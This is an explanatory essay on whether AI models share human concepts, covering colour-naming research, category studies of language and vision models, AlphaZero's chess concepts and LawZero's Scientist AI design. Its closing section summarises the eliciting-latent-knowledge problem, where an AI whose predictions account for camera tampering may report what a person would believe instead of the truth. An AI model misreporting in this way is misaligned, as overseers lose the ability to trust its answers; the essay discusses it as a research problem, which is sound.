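An invented world has four equally common colours that form two pairs. The colours in a pair look so alike that a speaker thinking of one can be only 75% sure it isn't the other. The vocabulary can have one word for all four colours, a word for each pair, or a word for each colour.

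| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | β = 0.5 | β = 3 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Two words | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | **−2** | −7 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | 1.41 | −1.57 | **−7.51** |

Bold marks the lowest number in each of the last three columns. Separate words for similar colours double the complexity and add little accuracy, so they are worth having only if β is above about 5.3.

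Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this to English and the 110 languages of the survey, choosing the value of β that suited each language best. All of them came close to the theoretical limit, with an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measures complexity by counting colour words. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), by the same researchers, attributes much of the difference between languages to small changes in β. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) suggests how languages could become this efficient. In its simulations, neural networks that learned colour words from one another and used them to communicate developed efficient vocabularies like those of people.

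This is good evidence for a ranking based on human categories, although the same formula would predict different words for a creature with different cone cells.

Perception doesn't fully explain how languages name colours, but it can explain why they describe reds and yellows more precisely than blues and greens. Edward Gibson and colleagues, who found this pattern, also found that objects in photographs are more often warm-coloured than their backgrounds. They concluded that languages name colours according to what people need to talk about. Zaslavsky's group tested this in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), using artificial vocabularies that grouped colours only by how similar they look. These vocabularies were also more precise about warm colours, so need isn't required to explain the pattern.

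The researchers then worked out how often people would have to mention each colour for a vocabulary to carry as much information as possible. The results for real languages differed from those for artificial ones, with light and dark colours needed most in the real languages. Gibson's figures from photographs also fitted the real languages well. People named colours that were common in objects more precisely, with a correlation of 0.83 on the measure the theory calls for, compared with 0.32 for the needs implied by the artificial vocabularies. So people's needs seem to shape colour words, though the evidence is less direct than Gibson and colleagues thought.

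### One ranking for a whole vocabulary?

A ranking that works for "raccoon" will not work for "yellow" or "shoe". James Hampton and colleagues found a similar contrast when they described things with mixed features. As the researchers replaced the features of a church with those of an art gallery, people moved steadily from one word to the other, but when the researchers mixed the features of two animals, people were reluctant to use either animal's name. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) argues that concepts do so many different jobs that we shouldn't expect them all to have the same structure.

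Even a single word can call for more than one ranking. Hampton reports that people rate whales as more typical of fish than their judgments about whether whales are fish would suggest, and seahorses as less typical. They use biology to decide what counts as a fish and resemblance to decide how good an example it is. Asking someone to picture a fish calls for a ranking by salience, while asking for a list of all the fish in an aquarium probably calls for biology.

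How much weight an interpreter should give biology depends on the speaker. Hampton thinks that people rarely defer to scientists about what words mean in everyday conversation, and that many terms for plants, animals and illnesses have a looser everyday meaning as well as a technical one. A doctor and a patient may therefore mean different things by the same disease name.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. Only 54% of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle, but 82% of another group agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle, even though anything that fits the second description must also fit the first. *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) notes that the colour vocabularies of particular trades or fields cover and divide the colours differently, depending on what their users need. A colour word may therefore have one range in a paint catalogue and another in ordinary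 talk.

A defender of naturalness could keep one ranking and let usage explain these differences. On this view, "yellow" follows appearance and "raccoon" follows biology because that is how people use them. This explanation is harder to apply to "water" if its meaning changes between a laboratory and a swimming pool. The defender would have to treat it as two words that sound alike, each with its own pattern of use, and an interpreter would still need to work out which one the speaker meant. Someone who prefers salience could count an animal's supposed essence as one of its salient features. But an essence that nobody has observed isn't salient in the way that stripes are, and this reply makes salience depend on what people believe about biology.

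One could also combine all of this in a single ranking that takes the word, the speaker and the occasion into account. It would not be a ranking in Lewis's sense, since his measure depends only on the property, and it would require a lot of information about people. An interpreter could do without it for most purposes, because things that look like water, gold or tigers usually are. The exceptions are cases like the town's rule about pools, where an interpreter who went by the chemical formula would let a resident fill a pool with XYZ, although a child could drown in it as easily as in water.

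## Whether more capable models keep human categories

If the interpreter is an AI model, its categories depend on its training. Most models learn from human writing and photographs, which should push them towards human categories. But training also rewards accurate predictions, and the categories that predict best may not be the ones people notice. Researchers have compared models' categories with people's, and some have asked whether the match gets better or worse as models become more capable.

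### Three kinds of agreement

A model turns each word or picture into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. The more alike two embeddings are, the more alike the model treats the things they stand for, so researchers can check whether the similarities between embeddings match the similarities people report. They can also look at how a model sorts and names things, or ask it to predict what people would say.

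These tests can give different results. A birdwatcher who calls a bird a robin may know that a beginner would say "bird". Similarly, a model could predict people's answers well even if its embeddings grouped things in ways no person would. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), several language models rated sentences much as people did, but the models' pattern of similarities between sentences matched the human pattern much less closely. GPT-4, now an old model, came closest to people.

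Companies keep the embeddings of their strongest models private, so most of what researchers know about embeddings comes from smaller or older models.

### Rosch's categories in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models on data from the 1970s. They digitised two sets of ratings by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Together these cover 1,049 items, such as chairs, oranges and dresses, in 34 categories. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

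To test category membership, they used k-means to sort each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. K-means looks for clusters whose members lie as close as possible to the cluster's average. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. Every model scored above chance. A model processes words in a series of layers, each of which produces new embeddings. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the embeddings that enter the first layer and about 0.55 for each model's best layer.

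Larger models were not clearly better at matching human categories. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older still and give each word a single embedding based on the words that appear near it, did about as well as recent models. Much of the information about human categories therefore seems to lie in how people combine words, and a model doesn't need to be very capable to pick it up. Shani and colleagues also followed one model through its training and found that most of the agreement appeared early and then grew slowly.

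The results for typicality were much weaker. If a model's embeddings had the same internal structure as human categories, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The researchers measured how close each item was to the name of its category and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the newer models that generate text. It was generally lower in the layers that separated the categories best.

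Shani and colleagues conclude that language models draw roughly the same category boundaries as people but don't capture which members people find most typical. This conclusion may be too strong, because two words can have similar embeddings for reasons unrelated to typicality, such as appearing in the same kinds of sentence. Rosch measured typicality by asking people about it, whereas Shani and colleagues relied on embeddings and did not ask the models.

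*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) did ask models about categories, using generics (sentences such as "Tigers have stripes"). For each generic, it asked how likely a member of the category is to have the feature, and how likely a thing with the feature is to belong to the category. The second question measures cue validity, which Rosch used to explain the basic level. Models' answers about cue validity correlated with people's average answers at between 0.34 and 0.77, depending on the model. For the first question, the range was 0.38 to 0.85. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for typicality, but they suggest that a model's answers can reflect the structure of human categories better than distances between its embeddings do.

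### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently people and models group things. They scored each set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × D,

where a lower score is better. I(X; C) is how much information, in bits, an item's category gives about which item it is. D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the average embedding of its category. The first term favours a few large categories, and the second favours categories whose members are alike. With β set to 1, the models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information aggressively, while people keep less compact concepts that help them reason flexibly.

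However, they measured D using the models' embeddings, which gives the models an advantage. In an invented example, a model's embeddings are positions on a line, with a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 5 and a trout at 6. People's similarity judgements give the same positions, except that the penguin is at 2, near the other birds. The table compares the two clusters that k-means finds in the model's embeddings with the human categories *bird* and *fish*.

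| Grouping | I(X; C) | L using the model's distances | L using human distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and trout | 1 | 1.25 | 3.13 |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; trout | 0.81 | 4.31 | 1.31 |

Each grouping scores better than the other when the distances come from the same source as the grouping. Since k-means searches for clusters that make D small, the models' clusters were almost bound to do well in the models' own embeddings. The result shows that human categories don't fit those embeddings perfectly, as the category-membership scores had already shown, but not that human categories are inefficient for people. When Zaslavsky and colleagues measured colour vocabularies against human colour perception, they found all of them close to the theoretical limit.

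Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between L, which measures how efficient a model's grouping is, and scores on MMLU, a standard exam for language models.

### What models say

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether two small models that anyone can download, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, prefer basic-level names when describing pictures. Both did, and both also showed the difference Rosch found between living things and artefacts, and the shift towards specific names that Tanaka and Taylor found in experts. Sawyer and colleagues think the models learned these patterns from the human data in their training.

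Newer models are less like people when naming an example of a category. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name members of various categories and compared their answers with the first examples people gave in a standard survey. The full range of human answers was available for 14 categories. With each model's most frequent answer counted as one vote, 75% of the models' votes went to the most popular answer, compared with 34% of people's. The models and the people had the same most popular answer in only five of the 14.

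Of the models' votes, 92% were for answers that people had also given. But the models' answers were much less varied, about as if they had chosen equally among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for people. This comparison is rough because the procedures for models and people differed. The difference in variety still matters for interpretation, because people have different examples in mind when they use the same word. An interpreter that always assumed the most popular example would often be wrong about a particular speaker.

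In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison by giving 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the same questions as the participants in 258 psychology experiments. Most of the experiments were about common-sense reasoning, such as who is to blame when something goes wrong, but some were about concepts. In the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. The most a model could be expected to account for was an estimated 93%, based on comparing one half of the participants with the other. In the video experiments, the best model reached only 43%.

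Among models whose size is public, larger ones matched people better, with a correlation of 0.81 for text. Once size was taken into account, newer models were not consistently more human-like than older ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that human-likeness has improved more slowly than mathematics and coding because computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes training examples easy to generate.

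They also asked models to state how answers would be spread across the options, which is closer to a test of prediction. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the best model score for text was 0.10, compared with 0.05 between halves of the human participants. For video, the best model score was 0.25, compared with 0.07 between halves. These figures don't cover the stronger models released since April 2026.

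### Lizards among the fruit

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) looked at where vision models differ from people. They showed 473 people sets of three photographs and asked which was the odd one out. Some sets had photographs from three different categories, so people had to decide which two broad kinds were most alike. Others had three photographs from the same category, so the differences were subtle. The rest had two from one category and one from another. They called the resulting dataset Levels.

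The two photographs with the most similar embeddings form a pair, and the third is the model's odd one out. The table shows how often the models' choices matched those of the majority of people, before and after extra training on human judgements. Guessing would match 33% of the time.

| Photographs | Before | After | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
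| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Models were best at telling one category from another, which many of them had learned to do. They were worst at judging how broad categories relate, and one did little better than guessing. In that model, pictures of lizards were close to pictures of some plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. People readily group a lizard with a fish because both are animals, even though they look different. A model can therefore recognise lizards reliably and still lack anything like the human category *animal*.

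A model can score higher than people by learning the average opinion, so the higher scores don't show that the models became more human than people. The researchers compared each model with the majority of five people, but compared each person with the majority of the other four. A person with an unusual opinion therefore lowers the human score.

The extra training used an earlier collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted the embeddings of one model, SigLIP, to fit these judgements. Its agreement with people on this task rose from 44% to 62%, close to the estimated maximum of 67%. They then used it to label ten million new sets of photographs and trained other models to give similar answers. Afterwards, the lizards were close to other animals. The models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. For photographs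 from three different categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The models that researchers pushed towards human categories mostly improved. When they had to learn categories from a single labelled photograph of each, they did better in 32 of 40 tests, and they also coped better with unusual photographs. This partly supports the view that human categories follow real divisions, since they helped with tasks that the training didn't cover. But people had chosen the categories in these tests too, such as kinds of flower and types of scene, so a model whose categories were closer to human ones had an advantage from the start.

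Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models before the extra training, but clearly worse than the models that had received it. Both Gemini models are now well behind the best models. Work from late 2026 suggests the problem remains, at least for models that produce embeddings. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), text-only models agreed with people's similarity judgements 57% to 69% of the time, and models that also handle images agreed only 52% to 57% of the time.

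Training on human judgements also helps models that combine language and vision. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 66 dimensions that researchers had derived from millions of odd-one-out judgements. This made the models' judgements more like people's and their embeddings more similar to patterns of activity in human brains. The models still did well on standard tests.

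*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises an earlier study that collected the same kind of judgement from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Many of the dimensions behind the models' choices, such as whether something is related to animals, were interpretable and similar to the human ones. Both models are very old by now, so the study shows that even fairly weak models can organise objects in a largely human way, judging by their answers.

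### Do better models become more alike?

If all capable models ended up with the same picture of the world, we would have less reason to worry about which one interprets us. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that models become more alike as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images, because they all approach the true statistical structure of the world. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. The hypothesis is about what real models do, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents describes conditions under which two models must share certain variables.

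Part of the evidence came from comparing which items vision models and language models treat as similar. Suppose there are 1,000 captioned photographs. For each photograph, one lists the ten others that a vision model treats as most similar, and the ten others whose captions a language model treats as most similar to its own. The score is the average proportion of photographs that the two lists share. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models had more overlap with vision models.

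Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of a model even when two models have nothing in common. For unrelated models, the expected overlap between lists of k neighbours among n items is

k / (n − 1),

or about 1% in the example. This doesn't depend on the models' size. But measures that compare the whole arrangement of embeddings at once have a higher baseline when the embeddings contain more numbers, as they do in larger models. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the best match will tend to be higher by luck alone.

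To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that each photograph went with a random caption, and recalculated the score many times. They counted only agreement higher than nearly all the shuffled scores. Most of the evidence that the overall arrangements were converging disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained and still grew with the models' ability. The models matched on which items were closest to one another, but not on how close they were. For example, two models might both place the sparrow closest to the robin, while one places the finch almost as close and the other places it much further away.

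Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims a very strong form of agreement, but that its evidence comes from shared neighbours, one of the weakest forms. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that measures of agreement differ both in what they compare and in whether they cover nearby items or the whole arrangement. When interpreting a speaker, agreement about neighbours would help a model guess that a word for robins might also apply to sparrows, but it doesn't determine where the word stops applying.

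*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) weakens the hypothesis further. It reports that newer families of language models don't show the original trend on the dataset that Huh and colleagues used. The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models depends on the kind of ability, and may be strongest for tasks that rely on knowledge of meaning.

Models can also share neighbours but differ in what they can do. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared three families of language models with different designs, all trained on the same text. Larger models shared more neighbours. But similar-sized models from the three families succeeded 34.5%, 5% and 0% of the time when they had to retrieve facts from earlier in a text.

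*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that pairs of language models agreed much more about the overall arrangement of sentences (about 0.53) than about which sentences were closest neighbours (about 0.10). This does not necessarily contradict Gröger and colleagues, because they looked at which kind of agreement grows as models improve, while the 2026 study compared the two kinds within the same pairs of models.

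Even if models converge, they may all come to rely on a pattern that people never notice rather than on human categories. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared models with people's ratings of what words mean and with their brain activity. Larger models were generally closer to people, but the improvement was greater for aspects of meaning that a model can recover from text, such as some to do with time and perception. The study suggests that text alone helps less with aspects that depend on the body, emotion or social life. A word like "colder" may therefore be difficult for a model that can read about cold railings but can't touch them.

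### More accurate vision, less like ours

Vision models give the clearest evidence that models can become more capable without becoming more human-like. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares models with the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects. For years, models that were better at naming the objects in photographs were also better at predicting how neurons there would respond. This stopped when models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate models explained less.

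The researchers found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of models on another set of recordings. About 30% of these models were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a much weaker model from 2019.

They also compared models with people. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object. The researchers then calculated which parts most affected each model's answer. The best match was a model of middling accuracy, whose maps of the important parts accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate models relied increasingly on other things, such as background textures and even labels in the picture.

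The more accurate models were still sorting images into human categories, and more reliably than before, since accuracy on ImageNet measures how often a model gives the name that people gave. But they were using different evidence to do it. If most pictures of some object carry a watermark, a model can use the watermark to name them correctly. As with the two readings of "colder", nobody will notice a difference until the object or the watermark appears without the other, for example in a photograph of the object that has no watermark.

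Linsley and colleagues reversed the trend by training models to rely on the same parts of pictures as people do. The models then used pictures in a more human-like way and better predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons. So greater accuracy doesn't require a model to process pictures differently from people, but ordinary training does nothing to make it process them the same way. These findings concern models that classify images, most of them several years old, and may not hold for current systems that learn from text and images together.

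Wu and colleagues considered whether language models show the same pattern, giving less human answers as they surpass people, and found no sign of it. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched people's more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. But its accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 79% for people, so these experiments are a poor test of what happens once a model is clearly better than people.

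### What AlphaZero found in chess

Chess is a better test, because computers have been far stronger than people for decades. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't have.

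AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. The researchers took a sequence that it preferred and others that it had considered and rejected, and assumed that some idea explained the preference. To find it, they looked for a list of numbers, v, that used as little of the network's internal activity as possible while scoring the preferred sequence at least as high as a rejected one at every step:

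minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity at step t of the preferred and rejected sequences, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

Many of the candidate ideas were useless or applied to only one position. To remove these, the researchers took, for each idea, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the idea mattered. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the idea only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

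Next, they looked for ideas that were new to people. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between grandmasters. In one of the later layers, AlphaZero's games produced activity that varied in 8,269 independent ways, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the positions were no more varied. The researchers kept an idea only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity that AlphaZero's games produced than from the activity that human games produced, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining ideas. The ideas that passed are therefore ones that human games express less well, though people may already have had some of them.

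Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and attempted new puzzles. Nobody told them what the ideas were. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
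| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' overall score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With so few players and no comparison group, it is hard to say what they learned. The second set of puzzles could have been easier, or seeing AlphaZero's solutions might simply have led them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and describe the study as a proof of concept.

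In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king. In one continuation, AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

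Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The grandmaster was surprised by the combination and by the priority AlphaZero gave it. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that one can recover many human chess concepts from the network's activity, even though nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. This is good evidence that some concepts depend on the game rather than on who is learning it. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts as people do, because information can be present in a network without affecting its choices.

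*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of their study, suggests that AlphaZero and people have different priors about which concepts matter in a given position. Players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, so they look first for moves that do these things. AlphaZero learned no such rules and will more readily leave its king exposed to gain space. If this is right, a mind can have most of our concepts and still rank them differently, and finding the concepts inside it won't show how it ranks them.

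The grandmasters' mistakes are evidence for the same conclusion. In the last set of puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters had understood the idea but trusted the strategies they already knew.

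## Whether a world model can use the speakers' ranking instead of its own

AlphaZero's unusual priorities made it a stronger player, so nobody had a reason to correct them. An interpreter, however, has to use the speaker's ranking of meanings even if its own is better for predicting events. This matters for a *world model*, a learned system that assigns probabilities to statements about how things are. If the model misinterprets a statement, its probability can be accurate for the meaning it chose and still mislead people who mean something else.

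LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has published a detailed plan for a system of this kind, the Scientist AI. LawZero is still building it, so one can judge only the design so far.

### Separating what people write from what is true

A language model learns to predict text, including false text. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on it would learn to say that the Earth is flat, and each further copy would make this harder to correct.

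LawZero's solution is to record where each claim came from. The training data would leave out the false claim "the Sun revolves around the Earth" but include the true fact that Ptolemy wrote it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call such a record a *communication act* in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Only direct measurements, the results of running computer code, and proved statements go into the data as plain facts. The main part of the system, the Predictor, learns from these records to give the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a probability of 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

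Most useful claims, such as that a certain drug works, will appear in the data only as communication acts. So that the Predictor can learn about them, Bengio and colleagues treat the truth of each claim as a latent (unobserved) variable. Whenever the data include "author A wrote X", another component, the Explainer, must include "X is true" as part of the explanation. It can also include other explanations, such as that A had something to sell. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations, and training adjusts the probabilities to account for the records as well as possible. If hundreds of independent doctors wrote that a drug works, the best explanation may be that it does.

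The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

P(y | x, D),

where y is the statement, x is any further information in the question, and D is the data. The prior behind it covers causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others, and it strongly favours short programs. In the standard version of such a prior, each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. This is close to the standard of simplicity that Lewis applied to scientific theories, except that the programs can use natural language as well as mathematics and code. Bengio and colleagues don't say exactly how to measure length, so it is unclear whether everyday categories or physical ones would have the shorter descriptions.

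### Two assumptions about meaning

Nothing so far ensures that the variable labelled "X is true" stands for X. Bengio and colleagues address this with two assumptions. They support both with informal arguments and say that researchers should test them.

One of them, which they call *factual latent dominance*, is that with enough data, the most probable models will explain what people write largely through facts about the world. People's beliefs usually depend on how things are, so a model that includes the facts should predict their writing better than one that leaves them out. A single fact, such as a property of a compound, can also explain what many people wrote in different places, which would otherwise need separate explanations.

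The other assumption, *adequate natural language semantics*, is that with enough data and computation, the Predictor won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically rule it out. Any remaining ambiguity should make its answer less certain. Bengio and colleagues point to the skill of existing language models, but add that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a variable stands for the intended thing. They also don't plan to start from an existing language model, so the Predictor would have to learn what words mean from LawZero's own data.

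Most of the support for this assumption comes from what they call *semantic anchoring*. The same words appear in "X is true" and "A wrote X", and again in paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and arguments by many other people. A variable that stood for something else might explain some of these records but would usually fail to fit the rest. Making it fit would take extra description, which the prior penalises. Fornasiere and colleagues also rely on this reuse of words across contexts. Bengio and colleagues say the system should give an uncertain answer or none where the anchor is weak.

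This is a good argument against wildly wrong meanings. If "colder" stood for *heavier*, the variable would conflict with nearly every record about ice and tea. Scrambled meanings such as *chegg* should also be rejected because they take longer to describe, as long as the language used to measure the length of descriptions isn't scrambled too. The argument is much weaker against a reading that fits almost everything people say.

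### The railing as a variable

Suppose the data include a message in which A certainly wrote that the metal railing is colder than the wooden bench. The Predictor also has to give a probability to "The railing is colder than the bench", and weather records suggest that both are at the same temperature. The right probability is close to 0 if the variable stands for the railing being *lower in temperature*, and close to 1 if it stands for the railing being *colder to the touch*.

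The anchoring evidence supports both readings. People often write "colder" because something feels colder, so the touch reading gives a simpler explanation of their messages. But the plain facts in the data include thermometer readings, and science textbooks explain that metal feels colder than it is. Since the data present only measurements, computations and proofs as facts, the Predictor's variables may tend to have meanings that instruments can check. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related worry that the Predictor might not learn to judge facts in subjects where it has seen few of them. They reply that it gets practice from having to consider "X is true" for every claim, but this practice doesn't determine which reading of X it uses.

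It is easy to construct a case in which the writing gives no help at all. Two models describe the same temperatures, the same materials and the same hands. In one, "the railing is colder" stands for a lower temperature, and people who touch metal sometimes write it by mistake. In the other, it stands for a colder feel, and they are right. Both models predict the sentence in exactly the same circumstances, so, as with *green* and *grue*, the odds between them stay where the prior put them:

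P(temperature model | D) / P(touch model | D) = 2ᵈ,

where d is the number of bits by which the temperature model is shorter. If d is 5, which is about the information in one random letter of the alphabet, the odds are 32 to 1. The temperature model then has a probability of 97%, and the Predictor gives "The railing is colder than the bench" a probability of 3%. If the touch model is five bits shorter instead, the answer is 97%. The Predictor is equally good at predicting A's message in both cases. But if A was telling a friend where to sit, 3% is the answer to a question about thermometers that A never asked.

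More training wouldn't help. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior and is rarely confident when the posterior is not. But here the posterior itself is confident, because the prior favors the shorter model. Their argument that the Predictor will be accurate therefore treats covering the intended reading as a separate condition and depends on the assumption about semantics.

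Real writing contains some relevant evidence, since people sometimes take back what they said after seeing a thermometer. They may be correcting a mistake, which fits the temperature model, or switching to another sense of the word, which fits the touch model. The evidence favours one reading only if one of these explanations is simpler or predicts the details better.

Declining to answer when the anchor is weak would be sensible, but the anchor for "colder" doesn't look weak, because the word appears in a vast number of records and most of them fit both readings. The weakness appears only where the readings disagree, and nothing would lead a system to check those cases if it hadn't compared the readings. If the system instead gives an uncertain answer, a single number can't show what the uncertainty is about. The table shows two questions for which the Predictor gives both readings equal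 weight.

| Is one colder than the other? | Lower in temperature | Colder to the touch | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railing and bench at the same temperature | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two identical railings, temperatures unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A thermometer would help someone who asked about the two railings, but not someone who asked about the railing and the bench, because in that case the Predictor already has all the relevant facts.

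### Does predicting text require the speakers' categories?

A defender of the design could say that no system can predict what people write without learning their categories. Bengio and colleagues argue that their data would include everything an ordinary language model learns from. One could recover next-word predictions by querying the Predictor for the probability that a text with a given beginning continues with each possible word. A good enough Predictor would therefore contain information about when people say "colder", when they take it back, and what they do after hearing it.

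This is plausible, at least for the situations that people write about. But it doesn't follow that the speakers' categories determine what "X is true" stands for. A historian can predict that a medieval writer would call a whale a fish, and still say that a whale isn't a fish. Similarly, the Scientist AI could store what it has learned about usage in statements such as "A would call the railing colder", and judge "The railing is colder" by a different standard.

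The design even makes this more likely, because its purpose is to prevent what people say from deciding what counts as true. That is clearly right for the shape of the Earth, which doesn't depend on how many people write that the Earth is flat. But usage does decide what "flat" means. When the Predictor gives a different answer from people, either they are wrong or its variable doesn't stand for what they meant, and it can be hard to tell which.

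An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how this could happen. The Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s², and Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to give this claim a negligible probability. But in general relativity, an object accelerates when it departs from free fall, and by that standard the ground is accelerating upwards at that rate. An accelerometer lying on the ground reads 9.8 m/s². A system with excellent physics and many accelerometer readings in its data might therefore give the sentence a high probability, even though the Society meant that a flat Earth is moving upwards faster and faster, which is false.

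### The diamond in the vault

The worry that an AI's concepts might not match ours predates LawZero's plan. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera would show after each possible plan. If a plan leads to someone stealing the diamond and tampering with the camera, the predicted video may still show a safe diamond. The AI must have accounted for the tampering to predict that video, so it should be possible to train it to answer "Is the diamond in the room?" correctly.

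But the AI may not describe the world in human terms. In one example, a person keeps track of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space. A *direct translator* would find the diamond among those points and report which of the person's descriptions applies. A *human simulator* would work out what a person would believe after watching the video. People can provide reliable training answers only for cases they understand, and in those cases the two give the same answers.

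Preferring the simpler program doesn't reliably solve this. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only the concepts in the question. But the translator gets longer as the AI's description differs more from ours, for example when it describes molecules, atoms and fields instead of solid objects. The simulator doesn't, so if the difference is large enough, the simulator is the shorter program. Any plan that relies on short descriptions to find the right meaning could therefore fail.

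Christiano and colleagues think an AI that reasons in terms of fundamental physics is useful to imagine but unlikely. An AI might instead predict social trends without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mixture that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. The Alignment Research Center announced their work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

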